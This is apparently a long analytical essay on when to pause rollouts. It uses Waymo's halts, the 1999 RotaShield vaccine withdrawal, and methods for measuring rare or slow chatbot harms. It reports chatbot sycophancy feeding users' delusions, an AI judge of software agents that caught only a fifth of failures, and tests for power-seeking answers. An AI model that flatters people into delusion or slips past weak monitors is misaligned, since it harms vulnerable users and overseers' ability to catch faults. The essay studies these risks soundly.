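Passing that distance isn't enough, because Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries and so don't show whether the miles were free of deaths. The 1.09 figure also covers all American roads, including rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. And Waymo replaces its software at least every few months, as its releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025 show, so no single version will drive 275 million miles.

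Serious-injury crashes are more useful than fatal ones for judging a new version because they happen more often. Human drivers have 0.21 of them per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it matches the human rate. The whole fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. This test assumes that a change that increases deaths would also increase serious injuries, which is reasonable for ordinary driving but less so for a new kind of failure, such as driving into deep water.

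### Halting one city, one road type or the whole fleet

If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on average, halting them can cause injuries. Stopping them all for a week would remove about four million miles of driving. If average human drivers replaced every mile, there would be about 12 more injury crashes, roughly one of them serious, based on Waymo's figures. The real number would probably be lower, because some people would take a bus or stay home, and because taxis drive some of their miles empty.

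A partial halt avoids most of this downside if the operator can tell where the danger is. In a flood, the operator can stop the service in one city while people in dry cities keep using it. But people in the flooded city who still have to travel may use a riskier alternative. After her Waymo failed to complete her trip in Atlanta, the newspaper reporter got home with a human driver. Infobae reported that she took an Uber, while WSB-TV reported that Waymo sent the car. The case for stopping is stronger when the authorities are also asking people to stay off the roads, as they were in San Francisco in November.

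Austin's request for a halt during school hours was a closer call. The human rate in Austin was 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo had none there. If the halt had shifted 100,000 miles a week from Waymo to human drivers, it would have added about 0.017 serious-injury crashes a week. Waymo's cars were illegally passing about 1.3 of the district's buses a week, so the halt would have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if each illegal pass had more than about a 1.3% chance of seriously injuring someone.

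The 24 passes recorded by mid-January caused no injuries, but by the rule of three they are consistent with an injury risk of up to about 12% per pass. The replacement drivers would also have passed some buses, which weakens the case for the halt. Waymo could have made any car that stopped for a school bus stay there until the bus moved away, which would have been better than either halting or carrying on. An unnecessary wait would usually have lasted a few minutes, and the rule would have prevented the violation on 12 January whatever the remote assistant answered.

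The freeway halt is harder to assess because Waymo's crash comparison leaves freeways out. Some riders will accept a slower trip on city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. Others will go back to human drivers, especially for trips to the airport. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, considers airport trips a large part of Waymo's potential business (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). But a car at freeway speed among construction workers could kill several people at once, and two rounds of fixes had already failed.

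Waymo was right to extend California's ban to its other freeway markets. California can only restrict cars within the state, but Waymo's cars elsewhere also ran its software, and cars in Phoenix had entered construction zones in April. How far a halt extends should depend on what caused the fault or, if the operator doesn't know the cause, on where else the fault could plausibly occur.

California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Kelety reports that the company is meanwhile testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests have the same weakness as Tesla's tests with careful drivers. A good specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane, so Waymo will need to count the times the car would have entered one without the specialist.

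## The rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999

In July 1999, US health officials suspended RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, after reports of a rare bowel obstruction. Parents had no other rotavirus vaccine, whereas Waymo's riders can usually find another way to travel when the company stops its cars. This halt is easier to judge than those at AI companies because researchers then spent years measuring the harm the vaccine did and the disease it could have prevented.

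Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and almost every child catches it by age five. Few die where hospitals can treat the dehydration it causes. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report from the US public health agency, estimated that the virus caused about 50,000 hospital stays and 20 deaths a year in the United States, and 600,000 deaths a year worldwide.

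RotaShield was a live oral vaccine for infants. US regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998, and medical bodies recommended it for all healthy infants at two, four and six months. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 600,000 infants received it within nine months.

### The warning before launch

In intussusception, one segment of bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Some infants need surgery, and the condition can be fatal. It affects about 1 in 2,000 American infants in their first year, even without a vaccine.

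In the trials before launch, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 in the control groups. The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases in all, chance could easily explain the difference. The trials were also far too small to detect a risk of one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which would have produced only about one extra case.

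This evidence was too weak to justify keeping the vaccine off the market, but it showed officials what to look for. The manufacturer, Wyeth, listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisory committee asked for monitoring after launch. In *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, Peter and Myers (2002) credit this scrutiny with the early discovery of the problem.

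### The 15 reports

The monitoring relied mainly on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes reports from doctors, manufacturers and families. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, says that VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. It received 10 for RotaShield by 2 June 1999 and 15 by early July. All 15 infants recovered, but eight needed surgery to free the bowel, and one had 18 centimetres of it removed.

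The number of reports didn't show that the vaccine was to blame. Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses. At the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, about 15 infants would by chance develop intussusception within a week of a dose (1.5 million × 51/100,000 ÷ 52). VAERS had reports of only 12 such cases.

But both numbers were doubtful. A later study that Peter and Myers describe found that only 47% of cases had been reported to VAERS. If that share applied in July, 12 reports would mean about 25 cases. Peter and Myers also put the number of doses at about one million, which would lower the number of cases expected by chance to ten.

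The timing was better evidence. All 12 infants fell ill between three and seven days after a dose, and 13 of the 15 had received only their first dose. Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that follows soon after a vaccination, but then VAERS should also have received reports of illnesses that began in the first two days.

CDC also had early figures from Minnesota and from Kaiser, a health-care provider in California. The table compares the number of cases in the week after a dose with the number expected at the usual rate.

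| Source | Cases within a week of a dose | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| VAERS | 12 reported | About 15 |
| Minnesota | 3 | About 0.5 |
| Kaiser, Northern California | 1 | About 0.2 |

Based on Kaiser's single case, the estimated risk in that week was 5.7 times as high as usual, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. CDC wrote that none of the three sources was conclusive, but that their agreement raised strong concerns.

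### Why the July pause was cheap

On 16 July CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. Rotavirus spreads mainly in winter, and the season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a short pause would expose few infants to the disease. CDC also expected better data within months from a large study that investigators had begun on 27 May, after only nine reports.

Because pausing had so little downside, even a modest probability that the vaccine caused harm justified it. At the earlier pace, doctors would have vaccinated about 230,000 more infants by November. If the vaccine would have caused intussusception in one in 10,000 of them, the pause prevented about 23 cases.

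The announcement also prompted more reports. By the end of 1999 VAERS had received 112 reports of infants who fell ill before mid-August, and officials confirmed 98 of them. Most of those infants had probably fallen ill before the announcement. An operator that publicises a suspected fault should expect a similar jump in reports, which doesn't mean the fault has become more common.

### How large the risk was

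The study that began in May compared 429 infants with intussusception in 19 states with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals. In *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) report that 17.2% of the sick infants and 12.8% of the healthy ones had received RotaShield. Between three and 14 days after a first dose, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high as for unvaccinated infants. The difference in vaccination rates was small because most vaccinated infants were outside this period when they fell ill.

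Families who vaccinate may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also looked only at the infants who had fallen ill, and compared the days soon after a dose with other times. The rate of illness was 29 times as high soon after a dose. A separate study of 463,277 children in ten health-care organisations found that the risk was 30 times as high between three and seven days after the first dose.

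An infant's usual risk over 12 days is only about 1 in 60,000, so even these large ratios meant a small number of extra cases. The studies' estimates of that number differed.

| Evidence | One extra case for every |
|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 4,670–9,474 infants |
| Study of ten health-care organisations | 11,073 infants |
| Hospital admissions in ten states | 66,000–302,000 infants |
| Hospital admissions in 20 states | 13,500–31,500 infants |
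| Consensus of a 2001 expert workshop | About 10,000 infants (range 5,000–12,000) |

The studies of hospital admissions compared whole states over time, without checking which infants had received the vaccine. Only 12.8% of infants had received it. Among a million infants, a risk of 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants would add about 13 cases to the usual 510, a 2.5% rise that ordinary variation from year to year could hide. Some researchers nonetheless took the lack of a clear rise as a sign that the vaccine was safer than it seemed.

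Another explanation was that RotaShield triggered intussusception in infants who would have developed it anyway. If so, cases among vaccinated infants should have fallen below the usual level a few weeks later. The workshop considered this explanation unproven. CDC later reported that vaccinated and unvaccinated infants had the same risk after 21 days, which counts against it.

The danger in the early reports was real, but the first estimate of the risk, one case in 2,500 to 5,000 infants, was two to four times too high.

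### The dispute over age

Officials had planned for infants to get their first dose of RotaShield at two months, but many were already older when the vaccine arrived, and doctors gave them a late first dose (catch-up vaccination). In *More on RotaShield and Intussusception*, Simonsen, Viboud and colleagues (2005) reanalysed CDC's data and found that infants aged 90 days or more had received 38% of first doses but accounted for 80% of the intussusception cases that followed a first dose. A first dose was therefore about 6.5 times as likely to cause intussusception in an older infant as in a younger one.

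If late first doses carried a higher risk, the launch data were unrepresentative, because an established programme would give few of them. Simonsen and colleagues projected one case of intussusception for every 11,000 to 16,000 infants vaccinated at two, four and six months. For infants given two doses starting soon after birth, they projected only one in 38,000 to 59,000.

CDC's researchers disagreed. According to WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009), they reanalysed the same data for its vaccine safety committee in December 2005. They confirmed a high relative risk in infants vaccinated after day 60, a group that includes most infants who would follow the official schedule. Too few infants had been vaccinated earlier to show whether their relative risk was lower. The committee agreed, noting that the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

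The two sides were partly measuring different things. Intussusception is naturally rarer at two months than at five or six. Suppose the usual risk, over the days after vaccination when the vaccine raises it, is five in a million at two months and 20 in a million at five months, and the vaccine multiplies both by 20. It would then cause 95 extra cases per million younger infants and 380 per million older ones. Older infants could thus account for most of the cases even if the relative risk was the same at both ages.

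Later evidence hasn't settled whether the relative risk also changes with age. According to *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, studies of two newer vaccines reported no such effect, but most infants in them had their first dose before 15 weeks. In the United States, the advisory committee had limited first doses to between 6 and 12 weeks of age as a precaution. Such a limit may protect infants, but it also prevents anyone from learning whether it is needed. WHO's *Age of administration of rotavirus vaccines* concludes that no adequate data directly support a higher risk outside the recommended ages.

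Most likely, late first doses caused more than their share of cases, and RotaShield was still dangerous at the intended age. Even the projection by Simonsen and colleagues puts the risk on the official schedule at about 60% of the consensus figure or more. The much lower risk for newborns justified a new trial but not resuming vaccination, because nobody had shown that giving any rotavirus vaccine on a newborn schedule prevented disease.

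The age effect also complicated the plan to resume in November. An infant who missed a first dose at two months in July would have been almost six months old by then, so resuming would have meant giving catch-up doses to another group of older infants. CDC could have avoided this by restarting only with infants who had just reached two months.

### Why the pause became permanent

Schwartz (2012) points out in *The First Rotavirus Vaccine and the Politics of Acceptable Risk* that defenders of US vaccine monitoring regularly cite RotaShield as proof that the monitoring works. They are right that it worked in finding the problem and pausing vaccination, but the permanent withdrawal is harder to defend.

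Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. On 22 October the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation too, because the studies had confirmed that intussusception was more frequent after vaccination. This answered the question that had prompted the pause, whether the vaccine caused harm. Deciding whether to withdraw it permanently also requires knowing whether children would be better off without it.

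The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011) worked through that second question as an exercise, using data available in late 1999. It assumed that three million American infants a year would get the vaccine.

| Yearly outcome in the United States | With RotaShield | Without RotaShield |
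|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus | 9.8 | 30 |
| Deaths from intussusception caused by the vaccine | 5.5 | 0 |
| Severe rotavirus cases | 17,900 | 55,000 |
| Severe intussusception caused by the vaccine | 420 | 0 |

On these estimates, keeping the vaccine would have halved total deaths and prevented about 88 severe rotavirus cases for each case of intussusception it caused. The estimates are uncertain, and the ranges for total deaths overlap slightly (6.5 to 24 with the vaccine, 20 to 40 without it). But they may understate the vaccine's advantage, because they imply that 1.3% of infants with vaccine-caused intussusception would die, while Peter and Myers give a death rate of 0.3% in developed countries.

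The CDC called the suspension a "life-saving" action and compared it to removing the Broad Street pump handle, which cut Londoners off from cholera-contaminated water. The comparison fails for the permanent withdrawal because the vaccine, unlike the pump, protected people from a more common disease.

There were still respectable reasons to withdraw RotaShield. Doctors were giving it to healthy infants, and many people think it is worse to injure a healthy child than to fail to prevent an illness. Timely treatment for dehydration could also keep most American children from dying of rotavirus. At the 2001 workshop, a Wisconsin paediatrician pointed out that rural areas may lack the specialists needed to treat intussusception. And if RotaShield had frightened parents away from other vaccines, the resulting deaths could have outnumbered the 15 or so it would have prevented each year.

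The decision depends heavily on that last effect, which nobody measured. The advisory committee could have offered the vaccine to parents who wanted it after hearing about the risk, instead of recommending it for everyone or no one. In February 2002 the committee reaffirmed the withdrawal, although the workshop had already lowered the estimated risk.

### Where rotavirus killed more children

The committee acknowledged that its decision might not suit countries with more rotavirus deaths, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. In a poor country where rotavirus kills 4,000 of every million children, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 2,000 lives. If it also caused 100 cases of intussusception, and 54% of those children died, the highest national death rate that Peter and Myers report, 54 children would die from the vaccine. The net gain would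 be more than 1,900 lives per million vaccinated infants, compared with about five in the United States on the 2011 estimates.

No other country introduced RotaShield. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* attributes this to a lack of data on how well the vaccine worked in developing countries, along with political and ethical concerns. One such concern was probably that a health minister would have had to recommend a vaccine that the United States had rejected as unsafe for its own children. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, note that some commentators thought the risk should have been considered minor compared with the roughly 500,000 deaths a year in Africa and Asia.

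The missing data mattered because oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries. But that was a reason to run trials there, and the withdrawal made trials of RotaShield much less likely. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2000 concluded that it would be unethical to stop studying rotavirus vaccines. Wyeth was RotaShield's only maker, so its decision to withdraw the vaccine from the American market effectively withdrew it from other countries too.

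Some of the rotavirus deaths in the years after the withdrawal would have happened even if the vaccine had stayed on the market, because poor countries would have needed money, supplies and evidence before they could use it widely. If RotaShield had reached only 5% of the children at risk and prevented half of their deaths, it would have saved about 11,000 lives a year, or 70,000 by early 2006. If those obstacles would have kept the vaccine out of poor countries anyway, the withdrawal caused few deaths there.

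### What it took to resume

The United States had no rotavirus vaccine for more than six years. Nobody knew how RotaShield caused intussusception, so the makers of new vaccines couldn't show in a laboratory that theirs were safer. They had to test their vaccines on enough infants to detect a rare side effect.

By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case. A placebo group of the same size brings the total to 60,000. Merck and GSK each ran a trial of at least about that size. Merck's trial of RotaTeq enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, and its main purpose was to look for intussusception. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the researchers monitored safety continuously and planned interim analyses, much as software companies use sequential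 tests.

Staff contacted parents roughly one, two and six weeks after each dose. Parashar, Alexander and Glass report in *Prevention of Rotavirus Gastroenteritis Among Infants and Children* that six infants in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group developed intussusception within six weeks of a dose. The confidence interval still extended to a risk 6.4 times that in the placebo group. The timing was more reassuring, because the cases didn't cluster in the first two weeks as RotaShield's had. US regulators licensed RotaTeq in February 2006, and by June GSK's Rotarix was licensed in about 30 countries.

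Poor countries waited longer because the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted trials in Africa and Asia first. In those trials, the vaccines prevented only 50–64% of severe cases, compared with 85–95% in richer countries. The WHO recommended rotavirus vaccination worldwide in 2009, ten years after RotaShield's withdrawal. By 2020 more than 100 countries had adopted it, according to Glass and colleagues.

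The new vaccines also turned out to cause intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil. The 35,000 or so vaccinated infants in Merck's trial would have included at most about two extra cases, too few to notice. At the upper end, the risk is more than half of RotaShield's ten per 100,000, but this time health authorities kept the vaccines in use.

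## Harms too rare or too slow for a first stage to show

RotaShield's side effect was rare, but researchers could find it because it appeared within days of a dose and they knew how often it happened without the vaccine. A chatbot may take months to deepen someone's delusions or make them dependent on it, and such problems also arise without chatbots, at rates that are hard to measure. A model may help someone plan a serious crime only once in many millions of conversations, but a single case may cause serious harm.

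### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had clinicians check them, and used a system to flag matching conversations. The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to the 900 million weekly users it reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

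| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved, but its February 2026 update gave no new rates. In August 2026, *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cited the October 2025 figure for psychosis and mania.

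McBain and colleagues contrast that figure, 0.01% of messages, with a survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used chatbots as "companions". The two numbers probably measure different things. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the researchers want separate counts for crises, requests for clinical help and wider emotional use. If an operator changed its definition between two versions of a model, the count could rise or fall for that reason alone.

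OpenAI's figures also count people who show signs of a crisis whatever the cause, and many of them would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. Only a comparison with a control group could show whether a new version increases the number of such people.

### How classifier errors distort a small rate

If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 560 true cases and about 500 false ones. The operator would measure a rate of 0.106% instead of 0.07%, and nearly half of the flagged users would be false positives.

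In general, if the true rate is θ, the classifier catches a share r of real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When the true rate θ is tiny, the false-positive rate f matters most. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe this problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site that measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. If both rates are 0.1%, about half of all detections are false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a classifier to search police reports, gives a similar warning about true rates near one in a thousand.

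An operator that knows r and f can correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing by r − f. In the example, this gives 0.07% again. But f is hard to measure precisely. To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, experts would have to check about 190,000 users who show no signs of a crisis.

Checking the people the classifier has flagged takes much less work. If experts reviewed 1,000 of them and found that 53% were real cases, the operator would know the rate of detected cases fairly well, but not how many cases the classifier had missed. In the example, it missed 140 people among almost a million unflagged users, or about one in 7,100.

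Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

A count of zero failures can be the most misleading result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored software agents handling transactions, and found that it detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. If such a judge flags nothing, there is no count to correct for missed failures, and only human review can put a limit on the true failure rate.

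### How many users it takes to detect a rise

Suppose an operator runs an A/B test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level. The number of users it needs in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, this gives about 148,000 users in each group. The operator would then expect about 104 people with signs of psychosis or mania in one group and 148 in the other. The last column below shows how many users the operator would need with the imperfect classifier from the example above.

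| Rise from 0.07% to | Extra people a week, out of 900 million | Users per group, perfect measurement | Users per group, imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 90,000 | 1.18 million | 2.70 million |
| 0.10% | 270,000 | 148,000 | 321,000 |
| 0.14% | 630,000 | 34,000 | 67,000 |

A group of a few hundred volunteers is too small for this purpose. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of 300 would have only a 19% chance of including even one person with such signs. ChatGPT's operator could easily find enough users, since 1% of 900 million is nine million. A company with 200,000 users would have too few, even if it put half of them in each group.

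If a classifier's error rate differs between the two versions, adding more users won't correct the bias. Suppose the new version writes more dramatically, and this raises the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.08%. The measured rate of harm would rise by about 0.03 percentage points even though nobody was worse off. In a test with millions of users, this increase would be highly statistically significant despite being a false alarm. Before halting the rollout, the operator should have experts review flagged users from both groups without knowing which version each user had.

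The gravest outcomes are too rare to show up reliably in a first stage, even with as many users as ChatGPT has. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The link doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused any of them. Even if the real number were 100 times as high, or 900 a year, a month-long stage with 1% of users would include fewer than one such event on average.

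### Finding rare cases without reading every conversation

Operators can check more heavily where harm is likely. Pinterest gives each item a risk score, samples risky and widely seen items more often, and then weights the sampled items to correct for the uneven sampling. An AI model labels the sample, and people check a portion of the labels. Dobi and colleagues found that the resulting harm rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so an operator that counted only complaints would have missed many changes in those rates.

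Suppose 1,000 of 10 million messages show signs of a crisis. That is 0.01%, the rate OpenAI estimated for psychosis and mania. A random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about two of them. If a risk score places 900 of the 1,000 among the riskiest 100,000 messages, a random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about 90, each representing ten crisis messages in the group.

The other 100 are harder to find because they lie among 9.9 million messages scored as safe. A sample of 10,000 of those messages would probably contain none of the cases, and by the rule of three, finding none would not rule out almost 3,000 cases among the 9.9 million. So this kind of sampling is good at tracking problems the score already detects, but a new model may cause problems that the score misses.

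Staff don't need to read the conversations. In the replay research described below, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details, had AI models do the labelling, and reported only totals. It used conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. These steps protect users, but using only those people's conversations may leave out users with the most to hide. If all links to an account are removed, researchers also can't see what happened to the same person three months later.

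### Why more users don't reveal slow harm

If a chatbot made some people dependent, but only after 12 weeks of regular use, a two-week test would miss this harm however many people joined. A test with ten million people would collect 20 million weeks of use, but none from anyone's thirteenth week.

Harm that builds gradually is almost as hard to see early. Suppose a new version eventually raises the rate of crises from 0.07% to 0.10%, and the extra risk grows with the square of time, reaching its full size at 12 weeks. After two weeks, the extra risk would be 1/36 of its full size. Detecting it then would take about 160 million users in each group, compared with 148,000 at 12 weeks.

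A first stage gives warning of slow harm only if the operator waits before expanding the rollout. If everyone else gets the new version two weeks after the first group, the first group's problems will appear only two weeks before everyone else's.

The evidence suggests that the real harms develop over long use, but how slowly is uncertain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the conversations of people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages in delusional conversations showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to go on much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Because the study selected people who had already had delusions, the logs can't show how often such conversations end well.

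Hospital records have a similar limit. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This may be because chatbots are especially dangerous for people who are just becoming ill, or because first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more. Either way, an operator couldn't protect this group just by excluding people with a known diagnosis from the first stage, because most of the group wouldn't have a diagnosis yet.

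Tests with long conversations can show some of the process before release. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30-message script, in which a simulated user slides from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. A test made of single questions could miss a model that responds well at first and gradually gives in. But a script can't show whether a better answer at message ten would change what a real person writes next.

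Small failure rates per response also add up over long conversations. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, a conversation with 30 responses would have a 26% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but some would contain several. An operator should count failures per conversation and per person as well as per response.

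### Following the same people for months

The most direct way to detect slow harm is to keep a randomly chosen control group on the old version and ask both groups the same questions for months. In the rotavirus trials, staff contacted parents on a schedule instead of waiting for reports. Chatbot operators have even more reason to ask. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a US survey of young people, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental-health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. About 92% of the users had found the advice at least somewhat helpful, so asking about satisfaction probably wouldn't reveal much harm either.

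Such a study can be smaller than a search for crises if it measures something more common. Suppose 0.5% of regular users become seriously dependent within six months on the old version and 0.75% on the new one. Detecting that difference requires about 15,600 people in each group. If 40% drop out, the operator must start with 26,000 in each. Dropouts can also bias the result, because people in crisis may stop answering questions and people who have recovered may stop using the chatbot.

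Software changes make a long comparison harder. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, a person followed for six months would probably use several versions. An operator could instead randomly assign people to a policy, such as a warmer or more neutral manner, and keep each person on it through every update. The study would then show how months of warmth affect people, but not which update caused the effect.

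There is little evidence of this kind yet. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues has close to the right design but was too short to show whether anyone became seriously dependent.

While a longer study runs, the operator can measure an earlier step in the process, such as how often the model agrees with plainly delusional claims. This requires far fewer users because the model's behaviour is visible immediately. But it is a proxy, and only following users over time can show how well it predicts crises.

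### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

For help with a serious crime, the operator's question is different. It wants to know whether *any* of a huge number of requests will get a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 requests may produce none, yet full release may bring billions of requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from the small test:

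1. **Collect prompts.** The researchers had a Claude model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.
2. **Estimate how risky each prompt is.** A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth try. The researchers estimated the probability p that each prompt would produce the harmful answer. One way is to ask many times and count. A faster way, which they used in most tests, is to calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
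3. **Study the largest values.** They converted each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, suggests that at the top of the range the share S of prompts exceeding a score follows ln S = aψ + b. The researchers fitted this straight line to the ten scores.
4. **Extrapolate.** The riskiest of n prompts should have roughly the score that a share 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting S = 1/n in the formula gives that score, which they converted back into a probability.

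The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts in a test succeed at least one time in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one succeeds on a single try |
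|---|---|
| 100 (estimated from the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (estimated from the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The total risk can be high even when the risk from each prompt is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an operator more likely to continue the rollout. A tenfold error is also large when the forecast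 is close to a halting threshold.

The researchers also tested for power-seeking and similar behaviour by asking Claude multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the probability that the worst instructions would produce the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

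These forecasts assume that later prompts resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so they tested only the effect of increasing the number of prompts. But criminals can change their requests after seeing what fails, and share whatever works. The researchers also tested increases of at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to pause, but a low one is weaker evidence that a release is safe.

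The second step can also require a lot of computation, since it takes millions of tries to measure a harmful answer that appears once in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sampling answers from this unsafe version, and weighting them to match the original model's probabilities. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain answer, each appearance counts as one thousandth. This method needs fewer samples to estimate the risk for a given prompt, but it doesn't predict which prompts people will send.

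### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Ready-made test sets are a poor guide to what people will send. HealthBench, a widely used set of 5,000 health conversations, contains 332 about mental health. According to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), 0.9% of those, or three conversations, concern psychosis. A model could fail all three without visibly changing its overall score.

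OpenAI's newer MentalHealthBench has 1,215 invented conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. That is enough to measure how a model responds in an emergency, but the mix of topics doesn't match real use, so the score can't show how often failures will happen. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of them from the mental-health AI company Slingshot AI, argue more broadly in *Beyond Simulations* that it is unknown how small simulated test sets relate to the way real users write.

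OpenAI has therefore begun replaying real conversations before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer, and have the new model write another. AI graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on live conversations to see how accurately the replays predicted misbehaviour.

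They tested the method on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For three releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of banned content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven right. The replay's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

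But simply assuming that rates would not change worked about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, though it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those are the cases that matter for a decision to halt, so the replay is worth having even though its exact numbers often add little.

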